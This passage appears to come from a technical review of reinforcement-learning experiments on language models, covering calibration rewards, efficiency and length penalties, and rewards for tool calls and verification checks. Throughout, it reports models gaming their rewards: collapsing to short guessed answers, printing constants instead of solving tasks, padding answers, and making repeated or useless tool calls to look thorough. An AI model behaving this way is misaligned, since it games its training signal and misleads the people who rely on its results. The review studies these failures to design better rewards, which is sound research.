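| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 51.4 | 48.2 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Search questions | 43.1 | 22.3 | 0.53 → 0.09 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Search questions | 45.7 | 28.5 | 0.45 → 0.12 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Search questions | 61.1 | 65.2 | 0.36 → 0.22 |

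Calibration improved in every row of the table. Accuracy usually fell by 0 to 3 points, but it fell much more in three rows. The 7B search agent gained accuracy on the questions in the table, but its accuracy on a set of unfamiliar factual questions fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

Some of the smaller accuracy losses depend on which baseline is used. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the correctness-only model scored 57.4% on mathematics when it had to state a confidence and 60.4% when it did not, so the Brier penalty lowered accuracy by either 0.9 or 3.9 points. When both models had to state a confidence, the one trained with the penalty scored higher on three of the five test sets and lower on the two from the AIME, a hard school competition. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the larger loss, 7.2 points, amounts to about two problems.

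The collapse of the 3B search agent is real, however. It scored 22.3%, well below the 34.3% that the same model achieved with search and no training. Its ECE and Brier score are identical to three decimals on all three test sets, as happens when a model states only 0% or 100% confidence. The agent seems to have given up on many questions and said so, as Xuan and colleagues also concluded.

Yet a Brier weight of 1 is supposed to be safe, though only by the smallest possible margin. At that weight, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model that has drifted to zero confidence gains nothing from being right unless it also becomes more confident. A search agent that fails most questions at the start of training could easily get stuck there. Model size alone can't be the cause, since the 3B model of Tan and colleagues kept its accuracy with the same reward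 on easier tasks.

Reducing the Brier weight to one third solved most of the problem. A right answer at zero confidence then earns two thirds of a point, and the 3B agent reached 44.5% on the search questions, slightly more than with the correctness reward alone. Its ECE was 0.31, so it lost much of the apparent gain in calibration.

Xuan and colleagues also designed a reward that is always at least 1 for a right answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one. The reward is 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. With this reward, the 3B agent scored 45.5% with an ECE of 0.30, and the 7B agent scored 69.3% with an ECE of 0.24.

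If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the formula is equivalent, apart from scale, to the ordinary Brier reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty, with the penalty weighted by β/(1 + β). That weight is one third at β = 0.5. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the truthful report is no longer the best one. The results are therefore further evidence for a Brier weight below 1, but only weak evidence for a new kind of reward.

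### Search results and code errors

Before training on calibration, Xuan and colleagues measured how tools affect confidence. They compared a 3B model without tools, the same model with a tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions that all three got wrong.

On questions from HotpotQA, average confidence in these wrong answers was 86% without search, 91% with search and 97% after training to search. Running code lowered confidence instead. On the 2024 AIME, the corresponding figures were 97%, 92% and 87%. The proposed explanation is that code often fails with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as evidence that it is right.

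The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems. The code agent was also not well calibrated, since 87% is a very high confidence for a wrong answer. Even after training with the separate-range reward, its ECE on the same competition was 0.57. But a delegated report resembles a search result in that it looks complete whether or not it is right.

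### Where the overconfidence comes from

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to express doubt, and two further mechanisms make the problem worse.

Some systems measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its final answer, rather than asking it for a number. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied this measure on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the correct label without reasoning first. GRPO was about 3 points more accurate on average but much more overconfident. For the 8B model on commonsense questions, GRPO reached 83.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.15, while supervised fine-tuning reached 81.3% with an ECE of 0.06.

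They then sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In at least 94% of responses, the models assigned the final answer a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the samples, and hardly any expressed doubt. In another test, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was again almost certain. The probability of the final answer measures how clearly the reasoning points to a conclusion, and is a poor indicator of whether the conclusion is right.

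Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that GRPO's normalization can also create overconfidence when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Suppose a delegated result has a 70% chance of being right, and GRPO compares two responses that judge it, one stating 80% confidence and the other 90%. Their average Brier penalties are 0.22 and 0.25, so training should favor 80%. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% response gets +1 whenever the result is right and −1 whenever it is wrong, for an average of +0.4. Training therefore pushes confidence up, and the same calculation holds at every level up to 100%.

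The Brier score encourages honest confidence only because it penalizes a confident mistake much more than it rewards a confident success, and the division removes that difference. The effect is most direct when every response in a group judges the same result, as it would for an agent reviewing a partner's work. In ordinary question answering, each response has its own answer, so a group can contain both right and wrong ones.

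*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for pleasing its user also damages calibration. An 8B model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost 1 for contradicting it, with a bonus for sounding certain. After 750 training steps, its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, up from 0.097. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse in the paper's title. The training may have been too weak. Before it began, the model had already resisted the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts.

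### Training confidence separately

One way to guard against calibration training harming accuracy is to apply it only to the part of the response that doesn't contain the answer. Ma and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. Correctness determines the update to the answer, and a calibration reward determines the update to the confidence. On mathematics, this method reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.13, while the same components without the separation gave 57.3% and 0.26. On programming, its accuracy was 51.5%, level with correctness-only training.

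They justify the separation with a proof that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, but the proof is weaker evidence for separation than the experiments are. Calibration requires lowering the model's average confidence, while making right answers more likely raises it, because right answers tend to be the more confident ones. But the proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target. Making right answers more likely also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the calibration loss is the square of that gap, this second effect is always at least as large as the first, and the conflict disappears.

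The confidence reward in this method depends on the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the answer's own correctness with the success rate of its group. Using distance from a right-or-wrong outcome encourages exaggerated confidence, and the mixture reduces this without eliminating it. With equal parts of each, an answer that is right 70% of the time, like its group, has a target of 0.85 when right and 0.35 when wrong, so the best report is 85%. Using only the group's success rate would make 70% the best report, but the model would learn nothing about which of its answers to a question are correct. That version had an ECE of 0.21 in the experiments.

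In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) generated answers in advance and trained a 7B model only to judge them, so accuracy could not change. For each question, they sampled several answers, measured how much these differed in meaning, and converted the spread into a probability of error. The model's reward increased as its estimate approached that probability. Its ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a Brier reward. On school mathematics problems it had not trained on, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.33 for the Brier reward.

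This may overstate the weakness of the Brier reward. Every response in a group judged the same answer, and in that case GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards pushes confidence to extremes. A target that is already a probability avoids this problem, because the division cannot change which reported confidence is closest to the target. The Brier version was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

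Smaller changes also help. Yaldiz and colleagues kept GRPO for the reasoning and trained the final answer's probability directly, toward certainty when the answer was right and toward an even spread over the options when it was wrong. This lowered ECE by 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +2.4 points, with a slight average gain.

Lee and Lee used a single reward but asked the model to state its confidence in its reasoning separately from its confidence in its answer. Their RL-ARC method penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to the Brier penalty, reaching 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% with Llama-8B. On unfamiliar tasks, the Qwen2.5 model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

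Part of that improvement is probably a general shift toward lower confidence. With the extra penalties, a model scores best by stating a confidence below its true accuracy. If both penalties have a strength of 0.5, a model that is right 70% of the time should state about 63%. That helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't make the confidence more informative. The Qwen2.5 model did not get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on those questions.

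### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler approach gives an intermediate reward for "I don't know" and doesn't require the model to state its confidence. TruthRL (2025) is one of several methods that use such a three-valued reward. Damani and colleagues tested a version that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. When they told the trained model never to abstain, it got 62.1% of HotpotQA questions right, the same as with the Brier penalty, so learning to abstain had not damaged its ability to answer. But its ECE was 0.31. The model had learned from the reward at most whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. They also warn that a model that abstains early in training may stop attempting the questions it needs to learn from.

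Xuan and colleagues tested a less direct method, which penalizes excessive searching and so encourages abstention. It slightly improved calibration in the 3B agent, but in the 4B agent, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.45 to 0.54 and accuracy fell by 9 points.

### How much accuracy calibration costs

These experiments don't show a fixed trade-off between accuracy and calibration. With a Brier weight of 1, a model that already succeeds on a good share of its training questions typically loses at most a few points of accuracy. The large losses have come mostly from models that failed often during training, or from rewards that are unsafe in theory. A designer with hard tasks should start with a Brier weight well below 1, leave out GRPO's division, and compare accuracy on hard questions with a correctness-only run. Average accuracy over all questions can hide the fact that a model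 has stopped trying to solve the hard ones, and its ECE may be low for that very reason.

Training confidence separately seems to avoid much of the loss. Damani and colleagues took the model trained only for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08. A second model trained to predict whether the first was right did about as well on HotpotQA without affecting accuracy, but this method requires running two models.

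All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current ones. Nearly all the tasks have short answers that a program or another model can mark as right or wrong, which is rarely possible for a refactored project. The experiments also train a model's confidence in its own answers. The experiment by Jenane and colleagues is closest to delegation, because the model judges a finished answer that it can no longer change, but that answer came from an earlier copy of the same model. Judging the work of a partner that has different weaknesses, or one that behaves well until the stakes rise, would be a harder test.

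## Training experiments on correctness and efficiency

Rewards for efficiency are easier to exploit than rewards for calibration, because a model can be brief or fast without attempting the task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues tested how efficiency rewards affect correctness. They trained five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, and two of the Qwen models on programming as well.

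Each experiment paired correctness with an auxiliary reward. Two of these rewarded qualities a designer might want, answers under 200 tokens and programs that run in under 60 milliseconds. Two others were deliberately flawed. One rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The other rewarded programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

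The table shows the share of held-out mathematics problems, in percent, that each model solved within four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Equal weights, GRPO without division | 17.4 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 3.9 |
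| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Lower of the two | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Constraint with a multiplier | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Gating | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

The models that failed under the brevity reward mostly produced about nine tokens, enough for the word "Answer" and a guessed number. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model answered 1 with no working, but the correct remainder is 4. Under the flawed reward, the failed models gave negative answers to nearly everything.

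Gating, which rewards brevity only when the answer is right, avoided both failures. The 4B model's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% shorter than the 310 tokens under correctness alone. Its single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%, a slightly larger drop than in the four-attempt figures. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for an agent that gets only one try.

The results for programming were similar. With the 60-millisecond reward, the 4B model solved 59.3% of problems when trained for correctness alone, 35.0% with equal weights and 59.5% with gating. Gating also made its programs about 11% faster. Although equal weights lowered the share of problems solved, 20.1% of responses were both correct and faster than the reference solution, compared with 16.4% under correctness alone. With the 3-millisecond reward and equal weights, the 1.7B model solved none of the 185 test problems.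 In the sample outputs that Li and colleagues show, the failed programs print a constant without reading their input.

### A good reward can still train a bad policy

These collapses could have two causes. Either the reward really does rank guessing above solving, or training fails to find the policy that the reward ranks highest. The measured rates of correct and short answers are enough to tell the two apart. Here are the average scores that three versions of the 4B model would earn under three of the brevity rewards:

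| Policy | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on correctness only | 0.351 | 0.473 | 0.118 |
| Trained with gating | 0.572 | 0.465 | 0.332 |
| Trained on the reward in this column | 0.604 | 0.280 | 0.205 |

With equal weights, the guessing policy scores highest of the three, so the reward itself favors guessing. GRPO also settled on guessing with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, even though guessing then scores far below both alternatives. The probable cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the small weight when no answer in the group is correct. Li and colleagues removed the division only with equal weights, where guessing scores highest anyway. They didn't test the more promising combination of a small weight and no division.

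The small weight worked for the 4B model under the negative-answer reward, possibly because always answering negatively yields less reward than guessing. A policy that always gave negative answers was right about 3% of the time, compared with about 20% for a nine-token guess. But the same weight failed with the 1.7B model, where every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended in collapse and smaller ones only delayed it.

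Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed to produce the policy that scores best under that rule. Before training, only 0.3% of the 4B model's answers were both correct and under 200 tokens. If that rate were the same for every problem, a group of eight answers would contain a rewarded one about 2% of the time. A correct but long answer earns nothing, so the model gets no reward for learning to solve the problem before it learns to be brief.

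The correctness-only runs used nearly the same rule, but models could write up to 512 tokens, and a solution that needed more earned nothing. These runs worked well, which suggests that the 200-token limit caused much of the harm.

Li and colleagues tried other remedies. A weak penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept the model from learning. Dropping the auxiliary reward from a random half of the groups protected the 4B model from the negative-answer reward, but failed in the other three cases in the table.

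### Other models and limits

Gating had a smaller advantage on the Llama models, which solved about half of their training problems from the start. With a 128-token limit, Llama-3.1-8B was right 62.7% of the time with gating, compared with 76.6% when rewarded for correctness alone. Its accuracy was between 55% and 62% with equal weights and the lower-of-the-two rule, and above 60% with the constrained method. Training with MO-GRPO still led to guessing.

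Gating reduced accuracy here partly because of the reward formula. In these experiments, a correct short answer earned twice as much as a correct long one, so shortening answers could increase the average reward until accuracy had fallen by half. A smaller bonus should limit the loss, but it made no clear difference on the 1.7B model. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% over a sixteenfold range of bonuses, compared with 31.0% when only correctness was rewarded. The division may again be responsible, because it cancels out the size of the brevity bonus when every answer in a group is correct.

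A model's answers can also collapse to a few tokens with only a modest loss of accuracy. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on harder problems, it reached 20.1% accuracy under correctness alone and 17.2% with equal weights, but half of its answers in the equal-weight run had eight tokens or fewer.

### The case for normalizing each component

Ichihara and colleagues report much better results for their method, MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward component before summing. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under plain GRPO, the readability score varied more and dominated training, and Llama-3.2-3B learned to write simple English instead of Japanese. A judge model preferred the GRPO model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of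 the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

Most of the Chinese failure occurred because the readability score did not penalize text in the wrong language. Once Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for non-Chinese text, such text fell to 1.2% of outputs under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The judge then preferred the GRPO model's translations 71.5% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 74.0% of the time. Normalization had protected the model from the flawed reward, but fixing the reward worked nearly as well.

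Their other two tests are less informative about trade-offs. One was a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives three noisy rewards. MO-GRPO learned faster, but the same option is best on average for all three rewards, so the test measures how well a method handles noise. The other test trained models to follow instructions, using a quality score that favors long answers and a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means the model learned very little.

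MO-GRPO succeeded in translation and failed in mathematics because the two tasks score accuracy differently. Translations get graded accuracy scores, so they can be ranked even when all of them are poor. When every answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the answers all get the same accuracy score and only their brevity distinguishes them. Normalization can correct a difference in scale between the rewards, but it can't create a difference in accuracy scores that are all the same.

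Liu and colleagues tested GDPO, their version of this normalization. They first trained models to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs with a 1.5B model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%.

GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, which complicates the advice to leave the division out. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, differences in format were probably too small to matter. A designer who removes the division has to scale the rewards sensibly first.

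Liu and colleagues then trained three models on mathematics, giving equal weight to correctness and to staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows accuracy on the AIME competition, with the share of answers over the limit in parentheses, both in percent.

| Model and length reward | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ungated | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
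| DeepSeek-R1-7B, ungated | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, ungated | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, gated | 55.4 (85.6) | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |

None of these models collapsed, although equal weights caused every Qwen model of similar size to collapse in Li and colleagues' mathematics tests. The length limits explain much of the difference. Before training, about 89% of Qwen3-4B's answers on MATH, an easier benchmark, were already within 4,000 tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests, only about 1% of the 4B model's answers were under 200 tokens. A model that can solve the problem within the limit has much less to gain from guessing.

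Even with the generous limit, correctness dropped while both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and it recovered only later. On easier benchmarks, accuracy usually held steady or rose, but all three models lost accuracy on AIME, where solutions tend to be longest. AIME is a small test, so a gap of two or three points means little, but Qwen3-4B lost seven to nine. These comparisons are with the starting models. Training on correctness alone might have improved on them, in which case the length reward reduced accuracy by more than these comparisons show.

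Liu and colleagues also agree with Li and colleagues about weights and gating. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. Gating raised the model's AIME accuracy under both methods, partly by allowing more long answers.

An auxiliary reward is safer when it encourages a step toward the main goal. For example, a program has to run before it can be correct, but it doesn't have to be fast. Liu and colleagues added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, this cut GDPO's share of failing programs from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed barely changed (65.8% and 65.6%). On another benchmark, TACO, the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

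### Adaptive weights and constraints

Another way to limit an easy reward's influence is to reduce its weight as the model masters it. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with two or three training runs per method. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, their method reached 49.9% accuracy with 856 tokens per answer. GDPO reached 42.6% with 487 tokens, and GRPO reached 33.2% with 834.

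The extra accuracy over GDPO therefore came with much longer answers. SAW, a method that adjusts weights according to how much each reward varies, is a fairer comparison. It reached 47.4% with 855 tokens, and the 2.5-point gap is similar to the variation between training runs.

The starting model averaged 47.8% accuracy with 2,212 tokens, so most of the trained versions gave shorter but less accurate answers. On AIME, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 28.3% even with the new method. The 50.0% figure is suspicious, though, because the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that about 86% of this model's AIME answers ran past 4,000. Comparisons among the trained versions are more reliable.

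The constrained method that failed in Li and colleagues' experiments is a simplified version of Moskovitz and colleagues' 2023 method. It requires only that half the answers be short, which a model can easily achieve by guessing, so its failure is weak evidence against the original method.

*LACONIC* (2026) reports better results from constraining the average response length of a 1.5B-parameter mathematics model. With budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, average length settled close to the target, and accuracy matched or beat that of other length-control methods. These budgets are long enough for a worked solution, which again suggests that the size of the limit matters as much as the aggregation rule.

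### Length penalties in reasoning models

Many developers subtract a small amount from the reward for every token instead of setting a token limit, and this can easily reduce accuracy too much. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a 1B model earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its answers to school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward had still risen from about 0.15 to 0.21, because using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it.

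Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes the incentive to guess, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty per token should be. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyzes this kind of reward and attributes some of the lost accuracy to a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty. A uniform penalty per token falls most heavily on problems that need long solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to estimate difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are correct and penalize length less on harder problems.

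*DLER* (2025) uses the simplest penalty, cutting the response off at a limit. An answer that doesn't fit earns nothing, and neither does a short wrong one. Training on small datasets shortened responses by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging only selected weight changes into the model recovered the accuracy and still left responses 47% shorter. The developers attribute earlier failures of truncation to poor optimization methods, and consider the choice of method more important than the form of the penalty. Li and colleagues' results only partly support this, since changing from equal weights to gating prevented collapse with the same optimizer.

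Shorter reasoning isn't always less accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length-control methods on mathematics and programming, and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. The model's most common answer keeps improving as reasoning gets longer, but individual answers vary more. An agent that votes among many sampled solutions may therefore benefit from longer reasoning than one that answers once.

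A length penalty can also correct a flaw in the main reward. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without one wrote longer and longer final answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The developers call this reward hacking because the reward favored long responses. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than without it.

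*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar lessons from a recommendation model built for practical use. The model reasons briefly before writing a search query. A fixed length penalty first led it to write good queries directly, with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the queries lost their connection to the user's input. The report recommends a quality gate and warns against rewarding an exact length, because a model can repeat itself to reach it.

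*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model trained mainly for programming and work as an agent. Training rewarded successful solutions and penalized tokens beyond a budget that depended on the effort level the user requested. The model first learned to solve the same software tasks with fewer tokens, and later made good use of the extra tokens at higher effort settings. The developers report high token efficiency but say larger open models such as Kimi K3 remain more capable. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty because the models differ in many other ways.

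### From small experiments to large training runs

Li and colleagues allowed their largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, up to 4,096 tokens and rewarded answers under 512. With equal weights, the model briefly collapsed to nine-token answers, recovered, and then oscillated, ending at 57.9% accuracy. Accuracy reached 66.3% with gating and 70.8% when only correctness was rewarded. The collapse was much milder than in the smaller Qwen models, but the longer token limit may have helped as much as the model's size.

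The flawed reward still caused accuracy to collapse at 30B. Accuracy with equal weights stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4%. The reward would have looked safe in a short pilot run.

The exact collapse rates probably won't carry over to large training runs. Few developers would ask a model that usually writes 1,900 tokens to answer in 512, and none would deliberately reward negative answers. But the flawed rewards stand in for accidental loopholes in the automatic checks of real training code, and a more capable model could be better at finding such loopholes.

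The mechanism also depends more on how often the model succeeds than on its size. Developers train stronger models on harder tasks, so groups in which every attempt fails can remain common. In a software project that takes hours, a run that gives up early will always use fewer resources than one that tries and fails. Beam shows that length penalties can work in a large run, but its reward combined credit for success with a budget for each effort level, so it doesn't support adding an ungated efficiency score.

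## Training experiments on checking and error detection

An efficiency reward penalizes every check, so a designer who wants an agent to check its partners' work has to reward checking separately. Most of the relevant experiments concern tool calls rather than checks on partners. A tool call is similar to a check because it takes time and may or may not change the answer.

### Rewards that count checks

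The simplest design rewards each useful call. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with a pool of 137 tools. Each question comes with a reference list of the calls it requires, 3.15 on average. When the reward counted required calls and did not penalize extra ones, the model made 18.3 calls per question, and 97% of its runs never reached an answer. Adding precision, the share of calls that were required, to the reward fixed the problem. A run that makes all three required calls and fifteen others has full coverage, but its F1 score, which combines coverage with precision, is only 0.29.

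*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a milder correction. Its reward penalizes only calls beyond a limit, which rises with the number of calls the task needs. Removing the penalty lowered scores by about 9 points across three benchmarks. Both corrections depend on a reference list of the right calls, which a real delegated job doesn't have.

Rewarding tool calls only when the answer is right doesn't prevent needless ones. When *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested such a bonus on a model that answers questions about images, the share of runs with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both the benefit and the harm from calls. The bonus can outweigh a loss of accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time without the tool, and a right answer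 gets a reward of 1, or 1.1 with a call, then calling the tool raises the expected reward even if it lowers accuracy by up to 7 points.

An agent can also make tool calls that only look like checks. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward came from a language model that scored, among other things, whether the agent had repeatedly tried to fix and retest its work. An agent can raise this score by running the same test command several times. The developers added a rule-based component that penalizes repeated or empty commands and never adds to the reward. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for this kind of behavior in research agents, where an agent makes plausible calls but doesn't really use the results.

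Rewarding restraint can make a model use tools too little. An early version of the reward in *S1-VL* (2026), a model that can crop and enlarge images as it reasons, gave a perfect tool score to runs without any tool calls, and the model stopped using tools.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes only calls that a judge model considers unnecessary. The penalty is 0.5 per call, half the reward for a correct answer. Necessary calls get no bonus, because rewarding them would encourage needless ones. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. This definition is a problem for delegation, because checking a partner's result would count as unnecessary if the result turned out to be right, even if the risk of an error justified the check.

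### Paying for appropriate checks

In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated in advance which checks would help. Their 4-billion-parameter model decides whether photos show the same physical object. If the answer is uncertain, the model can send a suspicious region of each photo to specialized matching programs, which return similarity scores.

Before training, they ran the model on each training example with and without scores from a matching program. If the model was right only with the scores, calling the program earns a reward and not calling it incurs a penalty. If the model was right without them, calling the program incurs a penalty and not calling it earns a reward. They relabeled some examples of both kinds as uncertain, and calling the program on those earns a smaller reward.

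Under a plain weighted sum, the model could collect this reward while giving wrong answers. The formula therefore limits it:

r = αR_acc + βR_tool + γR_fmt if the answer is right,

r = αR_acc + max(min(βR_tool + γR_fmt, δ), −ε) if it is wrong.

R_acc scores the answer, R_tool scores the use of the matching programs, and R_fmt scores the format. α, β and γ are weights. With δ = 0.06 and ε = 0.12, good tool use can add at most 0.06 to the score of a wrong answer, and bad tool use can subtract at most 0.12.

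| Tool and format reward on wrong answers | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Between −0.12 and 0.06 | 80.7 |
| Nothing positive | 80.2 |
| None | 79.5 |
| Between −0.20 and 0.10 | 77.1 |

The second row is close to the gating described in "What weights can and cannot do". A cap may have an advantage over gating because the model can still learn that a check would have helped when all eight answers in a group are wrong. But half a point is too small a gain to establish this without repeated training runs. The drop to 77.1% with looser limits is better evidence that the limits matter.

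The trained model called a matching program on only 12% of questions and scored 4.9 points higher than a version trained without tools. On questions about a single pair of photos, it scored 10.8 points higher than the untrained model. The untrained model got 23% of these questions wrong, and the trained model requested a check on 11% of those missed questions, or 2.6% of all pairs. Checks can therefore explain at most 2.6 points of the gain, and most of it must have come from better judgment without a check.

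The method also did worse than the untrained model on two of the six test sets. It scored 74.5% on TWIN-Eval, compared with 82.9% for the untrained model, and 79.6% compared with 84.3% on ILIAS, a set of retail products. Most of each loss also appeared in the version trained without tools. Training had emphasized hard comparisons, and the loss on TWIN-Eval came mostly from the other cases.

In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for its evidence as well as its decision. The 7-billion-parameter agent examines posts that combine an image with text, and identifies whether the text is false, the image is fake or the two don't match. It earns up to 2 points for citing the same tool results as a reference solution, but only if it also identifies the right kind of deception. Accuracy was 70.4% with the evidence reward and 66.1% without it. The untrained model scored lower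 with the full set of tools (26.0%) than with none (34.3%).

### Learning what to check and when to stop

A reward can also make the penalty for a check depend on the final verdict, without labeling checks in advance. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a judge that decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer, such as adding notes to every slide. The judge reads recent screenshots and lists conditions for success. Then it can either give a verdict or send a second model, the probe, to inspect unresolved conditions in the live system. Training changes only the judge.

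| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let s be the chance that the verdict is right without a probe and t the chance with one. The expected rewards are 1.7s − 0.7 and t − 0.3, so probing is better when

t > 1.7s − 0.4.

If the judge is 75% likely to be right from the screenshots alone, a probe is worthwhile only if it raises this to more than 87.5%. If the judge starts above 82%, no probe is worthwhile. The reward schedule penalizes a wrong verdict less after a probe. This creates a small loophole, because even a probe that reveals nothing raises the expected reward when the judge starts below about 57%.

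Training can't directly measure whether a probe was worthwhile by running the same case with and without it, because probing changes the live system and rerunning the original agent may not reproduce the same state. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed one attempt per case and compared its reward with the batch average instead of a GRPO group average.

The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. Untrained judges, from the same small model up to GPT-5.4, reached 68% to 70% when prompted to use the same procedure. The trained judge also used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with worked examples. But on the desktop tasks used for training, its agreement was about the same as GPT-5.4's (82.0% against 81.9%). Its lead came from the mobile and web tests, which had only 100 cases each. On the desktop tasks, imitating a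 stronger model's checks raised the small model's agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.6 points.

Wang and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training a computer-use agent. The share of tasks the agent solved within four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, compared with 45.7% when an untrained judge supplied the reward. The difference between the two judges is only four of the 280 tasks.

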